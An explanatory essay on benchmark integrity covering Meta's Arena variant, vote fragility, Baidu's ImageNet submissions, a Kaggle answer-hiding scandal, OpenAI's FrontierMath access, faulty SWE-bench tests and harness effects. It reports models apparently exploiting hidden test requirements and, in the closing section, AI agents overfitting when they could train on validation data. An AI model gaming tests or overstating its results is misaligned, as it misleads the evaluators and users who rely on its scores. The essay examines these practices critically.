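When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model took second place on Arena. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported that the ranked model was a different version from the one Meta had released to the public. According to the organisers, Meta had designed this version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to produce answers that people prefer. Meta acknowledged this and had mentioned it in the small print of its results. Arena had no explicit rule against the practice but said it would update the results.

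Luck has little to do with this case. Thousands of new votes might well have confirmed that visitors liked the experimental version, but its score would still have been an unreliable guide to the model the public could download. A few weeks later, the organisers gave an assurance that they publish scores only for released models, but that rule had already failed in this case, which attracted the most attention.

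*The Leaderboard Illusion* links Meta's private testing to its second-place ranking, noting that Meta tested 27 private variants before it made the ranked model public. This doesn't show how much the tests contributed to the ranking. Meta may have built one version for Arena from the start and used the others for unrelated purposes, or it may have found its best-scoring version by trial and error. The scores of the other 26 would help settle this, but neither Meta nor Arena has published them.

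Outsiders also had trouble reproducing some of Llama 4's results. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed this to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Such differences could make a model perform worse on one company's servers than on another's, but they can't explain the second place on Arena, which belonged to a different model.

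In January 2026 the *Financial Times* published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. According to excerpts quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in the people involved.

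LeCun was well placed to know, but he was leaving on poor terms to start his own company, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes. His main point fits what Meta had already admitted about Arena. His quoted words describe choosing a suitable model for each test, not training a model on the test questions. Each score could be accurate, but a reader who saw them together would assume that one model had produced them all.

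### Two votes out of 57,477

Another reason to be cautious about first place, besides private testing, is that it can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues found that deleting just two of the 57,477 votes in Arena's data would change the leader.

Testing the effect of removing every possible group of votes would take far too long, even for pairs, so the researchers used a linear approximation to the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They deleted the votes with the largest estimated effect, then recalculated all the scores exactly. Any change of leader found this way is therefore real, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

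Upsets have the most influence because the fit compares each result with the expected one, so a very unlikely loss lowers a model's score more than an ordinary loss. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the two deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13b and Stripedhyena-nous-7b, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, first place passed from one version of GPT-4 to another. A strong language model used to review the two battles classified both votes as unusual.

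For a model with 3,000 votes, deleting one very unlikely defeat raises the score by only about a quarter of a point. Deleting two votes could change the order only because the leaders' scores were almost equal. The standard error was several points, so nobody should have believed that one was better. Arena's ranks, which allow for overlapping margins of error, would normally treat such models as tied. The finding is mainly a warning against reading the list as an exact order, as companies do when they advertise a first place.

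The same test on other rankings needed more deletions, as the table shows.

| Ranking | Votes in the data | Deletions needed to change first place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, language models as judges | 49,938 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 |

Huang and colleagues think that MT-bench did better because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but a large gap between the top two models would have the same effect, and they found that sensitivity depends on such gaps. The table doesn't separate the two explanations. Human votes were not consistently more fragile than language models' votes.

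### New rules and a growing business

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena announced several changes. It stated that everyone may test several variants and promised to mark retired models clearly. The researchers had found that 205 of the 243 public models were receiving almost no battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Inactive models can distort the ranking because visitors' requests change over time. The share of requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that stopped receiving votes in 2023 keeps a score based on older requests, and that score still affects the scores of the models it played against.

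The organisers planned to label the scores of some privately tested models "provisional". Under the existing rule, a model could enter the ranking once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Under the new plan, if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the best performer's score would stay provisional until it had another 2,000 votes after release.

The label is useful, but it deals only with luck, and only partly. The best of 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each should score about 16 points too high. If Arena combines the old votes with new ones, the excess falls to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and about 3 after 8,000. Ranking the model on its new votes alone would remove the bias at once, although the score would be noisier at first. A company that tested exactly 10 identical variants would also gain about 12 points on average without crossing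 the threshold for a label.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of private variants per company, stop companies from withdrawing scores and publish the results of every variant. Willison suggested a footnote for each leading model with the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores. The organisers included none of these proposals in their plans and defended publishing results only for publicly available models.

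Arena also has interests in the matter. It began as a university project and is now a company that does paid work for AI laboratories, including some whose models it ranks. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to The Decoder. Its ranking is valuable to these laboratories only if the public trusts it, which gives Arena a reason to be strict. But Arena also needs them to keep submitting models, and they may be less willing to test early versions there if all their failures become public.

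## What happened when competitors had privileged access to test sets?

Private testing on Chatbot Arena gave some companies more attempts than others, but none could know in advance how visitors would vote. With a fixed test, a competitor might obtain the answers beforehand. Privileged access to such a test can take four forms.

Extra scored submissions help a competitor pick a model that scores well by chance or adapt to the test examples. A competitor who has the questions can pay experts to answer them, or collect training data that resembles them. One who has the answers can copy them, train on them, or score any number of models without an organiser keeping count. Funding or owning a test doesn't raise a score by itself, but a funder may receive questions and answers under the agreement and may control what the organiser can tell the public.

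### Thirty accounts on the ImageNet server

Contestants in the ImageNet challenge sent their predictions to a server that held the secret test labels, and the rules allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March.

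Baidu's team had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). The organisers noticed the irregular submissions on 14 May. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked Baidu not to enter the challenge or use the server for 12 months.

They described two advantages of extra submissions: picking the luckiest of several similar models, and using test results to decide which methods to develop further. The best-of-N calculation suggests that the first advantage was small, and that breaking the rule added only about 0.03 points to it. On ImageNet's 100,000 test images, the score of a model with a 4.6% error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good models with independent errors would look about 0.18 points better than it was, a gain equal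 to most of Baidu's lead over Google. The best of the 48 permitted submissions would have gained about 0.15 points. The second advantage, adaptive overfitting, could have been larger, but nobody has measured it.

*A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* argues that the team deliberately tuned its hyperparameters on the test set. Its evidence is a chart of the team's scores, in which some submissions form tight clusters and the last cluster ends with the record score. The pattern is suggestive, but the analysis is by an outsider without access to the team's records.

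The team's leader, Ren Wu, signed an apology for exceeding the limit. Baidu then dismissed him and told its staff that an internal inquiry had found he directed junior engineers to break the rule. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". He read the limit as two submissions per person per week, which would have allowed the paper's five authors about 260 in total. Even under that reading, five people could have made only 10 a week, far fewer than the team made in those five days in March, and they would not have needed 30 accounts.

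### Hidden answers in a pet-adoption contest

A contestant who has the answers can gain far more. In a Kaggle contest for the Malaysian adoption site PetFinder.my, teams predicted how quickly pets would find homes. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1. Nine months later, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had placed sixth, found encoded test answers in BestPetting's code while helping PetFinder.my put the winning solutions to use.

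The team had probably scraped the answers from Kaggle or from PetFinder.my's own site. It hid the decoding step behind layers of functions with generic names such as "get_dict" and "process". Minixhofer calculated that without the answers the entry would have scored about 0.43 and placed roughly 100th.

Vice reports that the team substituted the real answer for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously perfect result. This is hard to reconcile with the scores. The contest used quadratic weighted kappa, which compares a model's squared errors with those expected by chance. Correcting a random tenth of the predictions would remove about a tenth of the error and raise the score from 0.43 to only about 0.48. Correcting all but a tenth would raise it to about 0.94, much closer to the winning score, so the team probably copied most of the answers.

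Kaggle disqualified the team in 2020 and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, whom it identified as the key person behind the fraud. Pleskov apologised, said he intended to return the prize money and explained that he had wanted ranking points more than cash. He also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai.

Kaggle's private leaderboard exposes ordinary overfitting, but comparing public and private scores can't detect cheating by a contestant who has the answers to both parts of the test set. Even a score of 0.912, in a contest where 0.43 was enough for about 100th place, did not lead to a disqualification until someone read the code. Minixhofer proposed that Kaggle make every winning solution public.

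Contestants can sometimes work out a test set's answers from the scores their submissions receive. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* describes how Whitehill did this in the first stage of a cervical cancer contest. Log loss depends on the probability a contestant gives to each correct answer. Whitehill took a few examples at a time and chose different probabilities for each, so that the score revealed which combination of answers was correct. By repeating this, he reached a perfect log loss of 0.00000 and placed fourth of 848 contestants without downloading the training data.

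### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

OpenAI competed on FrontierMath, a test it had paid for. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated its paper that day with a sentence thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

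The sentence did not mention that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch acknowledged this in January 2025, after one of its contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the statements and solutions except the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising.

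Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch conceded that many had not known this and that it should have been more open with them.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and this one covered only training. OpenAI had access to the test that its rivals lacked, and it could keep its promise while still running the test on many versions of a model and developing the ones that did best. A comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that being able to run the test at any time makes this kind of hill climbing easier.

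OpenAI's Nat McAleese claimed more broadly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 (the model before o3) or o3 at all. That would rule out tuning as well as training, but outsiders can't verify it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's own question about this when he reported these remarks in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025).

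Marcus was asking for information, though, and he offered no evidence of cheating. The ImageNet server's records showed that Baidu's team had exceeded the submission limit, and BestPetting's code contained the stolen answers. The established fault in the FrontierMath case is an undisclosed conflict of interest. Mathematicians wrote problems without knowing who would receive them, and for a month readers judged a record score without knowing that the company announcing it owned the test.

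### Did the access raise OpenAI's scores?

Picking the luckiest of many models can't explain o3's score of 25%. The test probably had 180 problems at the time, and if 1,000 models each solved 2% on average, the best would be expected to score only about 6%. Training on the solutions could have produced o3's score, so the later evidence matters more.

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model. The score was about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible innocent explanations for OpenAI's higher score. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts), allowed more computing time per question, or tested on a different set of problems. Epoch used 290 problems and OpenAI apparently used 180.

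OpenAI had also mentioned the computing time in December, when its research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 exceeded 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that a lower figure in OpenAI's December results matched Epoch's. The released model was also different from the one tested in December. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said that the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation also found the released o3 much weaker than the December preview on the foundation's abstract puzzles. A gap on FrontierMath therefore doesn't need a special explanation.

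The low score Epoch measured is mild evidence that o3 had not memorised the answers. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of those 290 problems, and a model that had memorised them should have solved far more than a tenth of the set. But OpenAI may have received some solutions after it trained o3, and a model can benefit from training on similar problems without memorising any answers.

A holdout set gives a more direct test. Roger Montti reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, promised to evaluate o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen and said the result would be "airtight". Glazer also said Epoch would choose the holdout problems at random from a larger set, which would make them about as hard as the rest on average. But under Epoch's published terms, OpenAI was to receive the statements of the holdout problems. The April score covered problems whose solutions OpenAI had, so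 it was not the promised test either.

Epoch later published such comparisons for newer OpenAI models. FrontierMath now has a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a smaller set of research-level problems (Tier 4). According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has every problem statement in Tiers 1–3 and all but 53 of the solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch has withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. The table combines these results with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

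| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, at least once in two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not received, the opposite of what leaked solutions would produce. The most likely reason is that those 20 problems happen to be easier. The agreement among the three models adds little evidence, because they all answered the same 48 problems.

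On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. With 53 held-out problems, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to one of 25 points. Epoch reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. The holdout is large enough to reveal wholesale memorisation, and there was no sign of it, but it is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from tuning.

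### How well do the defences work?

Submission limits slow lucky picks and adaptive overfitting, but only if organisers can tell who is submitting. Baidu's 30 accounts could have made 60 submissions a week, and the organisers took more than five months to notice. Limits also don't stop a competitor who has the answers and can score models privately. OpenAI could have run FrontierMath 200 times in a week without leaving a trace on Epoch's computers.

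Keeping the answers secret is a stronger defence, but only if they are secret everywhere. PetFinder.my's answers were facts about real animals, and Kaggle could not control every place where those facts might appear. Whitehill's attack shows that detailed scores can leak answers too. Competitors who have the questions can also work out the answers themselves. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so solving the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 would cost a large company very little.

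The best holdout is one whose questions the developer has never seen, as with the 20 in Tier 4. But a closed model runs on its developer's own computers, so an evaluator has to send every question there in readable form. The developer could identify the questions by the evaluator's account or standard prompt, store them, and pay experts to solve them before training the next model. It might promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator would have to trust that promise.

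Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical trouble with OpenAI's API, so the held-out Tier 4 questions went through OpenAI's service. There is no sign that OpenAI collected them, but it has now had an opportunity to see them, so any later model's score on those questions depends partly on trust.

Evaluators can avoid sending test questions to a model's developer when the model's parameters are public. For data security, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers run by another company, Fireworks, so the questions never reached DeepSeek, though Fireworks could have read them. Requests to Fireworks often failed, so Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. The developer of a closed model could offer similar protection by letting an evaluator run the model on computers the developer can't monitor, but the developer would then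 have to trust the evaluator with the model's parameters.

Independent runs also prevent the developer from choosing the settings or publishing only its best attempt. Epoch's April score was for the version of o3 that customers could use, while OpenAI's December figure was for one they couldn't. But some evaluations are only partly independent. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI conducted. Epoch graded the answers but did not control how OpenAI produced them. xAI, the developer of Grok, paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4. Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result.

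Disclosing funding doesn't remove an advantage, but it lets readers discount a score and lets contributors decide whether to take part. The disclosure has to cover access as well as money. In December 2024, Epoch thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems. Epoch has since promised to disclose funding and access from the outset.

### What outsiders lose when a test is hidden

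Keeping a test private makes cheating harder, but it also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists only twelve public problems from a full set of 338. Outsiders can't judge whether the rest measure research ability or can be solved by some shortcut, and they can't search the web for near-copies that a model might have seen. When two scores differ, as OpenAI's and Epoch's did for o3, outsiders can't rerun the test to find out why.

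Mistakes also last longer when outsiders can't see the test set. ImageNet's images and validation labels were public, so independent teams could relabel the images and show where the original labels were wrong. Outside users of FrontierMath could not check its problems this way, and Epoch did not correct or remove the faulty ones, which made up 42% of the set, until June 2026.

Keeping a test secret also costs money, because people have to write new problems, guard them and run every evaluation. Epoch approached several funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The need for funding can bring back the conflict of interest, since the companies with the most money to spend on hard tests are often the ones whose models will be tested.

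Epoch AI has tried a different arrangement for a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. On its *FrontierMath* page for these problems, it offers paid access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and promises to grant that access on uniform terms and never exclusively to one company. Anyone may read the questions, and no developer can have obtained the answers in advance because nobody knows them. This arrangement works only for tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy for a program to check, and each problem stops being useful once someone publishes a solution.

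## Does a higher benchmark score still mean a more capable system?

A higher benchmark score means a more capable system only if the score repeats on new questions of the same kind and those questions measure the ability the benchmark is named for. A company can therefore publish a misleading score even if it keeps the test's questions out of its training data and reports every attempt. The fresh test sets for ImageNet and GSM8K mainly checked the first condition. The second is called construct validity, and a benchmark can lack it even when its scores repeat almost perfectly. Models' scores on SQuAD, for example, barely changed on new questions about Wikipedia, but they fell much further than human readers' scores on questions about Amazon reviews.

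### Practice for the type of question

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines "training on the test task", which means using knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, even without its actual questions. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to their pre-training text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training data by comparing how the alternatives scored on benchmarks, a clear example of the outer loop. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider any of this malpractice, but they argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

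They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computation, so the researchers fitted a formula that allows for it:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the computation spent on pre-training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

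The researchers then trained every model on the same material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. After three passes through this material, θ was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

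Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers gave copies of the older models practice. The copies then beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared once both groups had practised further.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models had an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so contamination is a poor explanation. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice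 questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

Equal practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models seemed to make better use of computation than the Llama 2 and Pythia models. Afterwards, all three families followed roughly the same trend. The adjustment also shrank the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of computation to about a sixth of its original size.

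Whether to adjust a score depends on how the score will be used. People take MMLU to measure knowledge, so a gain from familiarity with its format is misleading. But a model that has practised mathematics problems really can solve more of them, and someone choosing a model to use as it is should look at the unadjusted score. The adjusted score is more useful for judging whether a developer has found a better way to train models. The comparison holds computation fixed, so it gives no reason to doubt gains from using more computation.

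Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on each benchmark's training set before testing it. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. If we ignore ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of pairs, up from 76%. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55 before the extra training and 0.84 after.

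This procedure requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that works without a training set and also brings the GSM8K and MathQA rankings much closer together. Both methods require the evaluator to train the model, which is difficult when its developer keeps the parameters private.

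### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

Programming benchmarks seem closer to real work than multiple-choice questions. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests then check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became standard in model announcements.

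In early 2025, the best models solved between 40% and 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

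OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for features outside the task. One of these tasks was based on a repair that fixed three problems, but the task description covered only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

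OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

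Some models apparently knew of requirements that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. Its reasoning on one of them included a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description did not mention. Because faulty tests lower scores while contamination raises them, a gain of a few points near the top is hard to interpret.

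OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to retire a benchmark that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that others could check, and later found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended.

That benchmark has longer tasks, also taken from the histories of software projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Human-supervised AI agents had counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers had counted 249. Both examined only the 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter, so they may have missed others.

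The record score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 were sound, so the record-holder must have passed at least 56 broken ones. In about 30 of the broken tasks, the main fault the agents found was that the tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions through. Even if the model passed all of these, it must have passed at least 26 others despite tests that were too strict or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from the surrounding code, or seen the original solution in training.

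### Would anyone accept the code?

Even a patch that passes sound tests may not be good enough to use. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, and METR didn't tell them which patches were AI-written.

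The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent judgments. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

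The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, some because they broke other code, and others because they didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't treat the gap between automatic scores and acceptance rates as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. METR also found weak evidence that automatic scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but this evidence disappeared when it looked only at models that had held the record.

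METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automatic tests. When it checked this on 27 tasks, it found an exception in only one. OpenAI's audit suggests that correct patches fail the tests more often than that. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style. But 27 tasks are too few to show how often METR's assumption is wrong.

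### The software around the model

A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes a task to the model and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score measures how few actions the model needs compared with people.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves in long games. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

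ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra on a restricted set of games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer built for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

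| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That 55-point improvement is still large, but the other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

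Both scores are useful. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get. But the harness gives developers one more thing to tune, and readers need to know whether a model's rivals had the same help. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately and labels each one. It also says it isn't claiming Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

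### New weights and corrected questions

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any one harness or faulty question, but someone has to choose the tests and their weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its Intelligence Index in September 2026. It replaced one test, adopted a harder version of Terminal-Bench, and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%. On the revised index, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 53 points.

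The choice of weights can easily break such a tie. Astra scored 7.1 points higher than Fable on Terminal-Bench, which counts for 10% of the index, so that test gave it an advantage of 0.7 index points. Fable did better on SciCode, another coding test with the same weight. Moving SciCode's weight to Terminal-Bench would shift the gap in Astra's favor by at least another 0.7 points, and the opposite change would favor Fable. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version, 5.0.1, which leaves out SciCode and two other tests that together made up a quarter of the September index.

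Corrections can also change what a score means. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath problems because of faults. If every one of those problems had been impossible to answer correctly, no model could have scored more than 58% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which had solved about half of the problems in Tiers 1–3, would have been close to the maximum. Many of the faults were probably less serious, but most readers could not have known how many of the model's failures were caused by faulty problems. The earlier comparison between problems whose solutions OpenAI had and those it did not also used the uncorrected set, so faults could have affected the result if they were more common in one group.

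### When different measures rise together

Faults in individual tests can't easily explain why very different measures have improved together. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In METR's January 2026 figures, this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth, a small change compared with a sixtyfold increase.

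A leaked answer key or a generous harness would raise scores on one test or a few similar ones, but it would not make models better at long tasks from another organisation. Maintainers in METR's patch study also accepted far more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which suggests that the newer model was more capable.

The experiment by Guanhua Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence of a shared ability. Benchmarks agreed more closely after the models had equal practice, whereas they should have agreed less if the only cause was that some models had practised more for tests in general. A single common factor then accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of that factor is probably model size and training computation, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The pattern may also look tidier because the researchers left out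 six benchmarks with anomalies, such as extra training that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. They tested no model near the size of today's leading ones.

Agreement between benchmarks still can't show how much of the rise would carry over to work that doesn't resemble a test. Suppose that model j's score on test i is

xᵢⱼ = aᵢgⱼ + bᵢpⱼ + noise,

where g is general ability, p is practice with test-like tasks, and a and b are how much each one helps on that test. If developers increase g and p together, scores on every test will rise and the tests will agree, but the scores alone can't tell us how much of the gain came from each. Most of these tests also have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check, so they can all overstate a model's usefulness in the same way.

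Researchers have to measure a model's effect on real work to find out how useful it is. METR studied AI tools from early 2025 and found that open-source developers worked more slowly with them, even though the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. Benchmark scores could correctly rank those models above their predecessors and still be a poor guide to how much they would help. Those models are now old, so the study doesn't show whether current ones slow developers down.

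## Does the search overfit more when AI agents run it?

AI agents running the outer loop have overfitted only a little when they searched against a large validation set that they couldn't see. Their scores were less reliable when they measured their own results, and badly wrong when they could train on the validation data. Human researchers didn't do the same tasks under the same conditions in these experiments, so we can't tell directly whether agents overfit more than people do.

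### A hundred experiments a night

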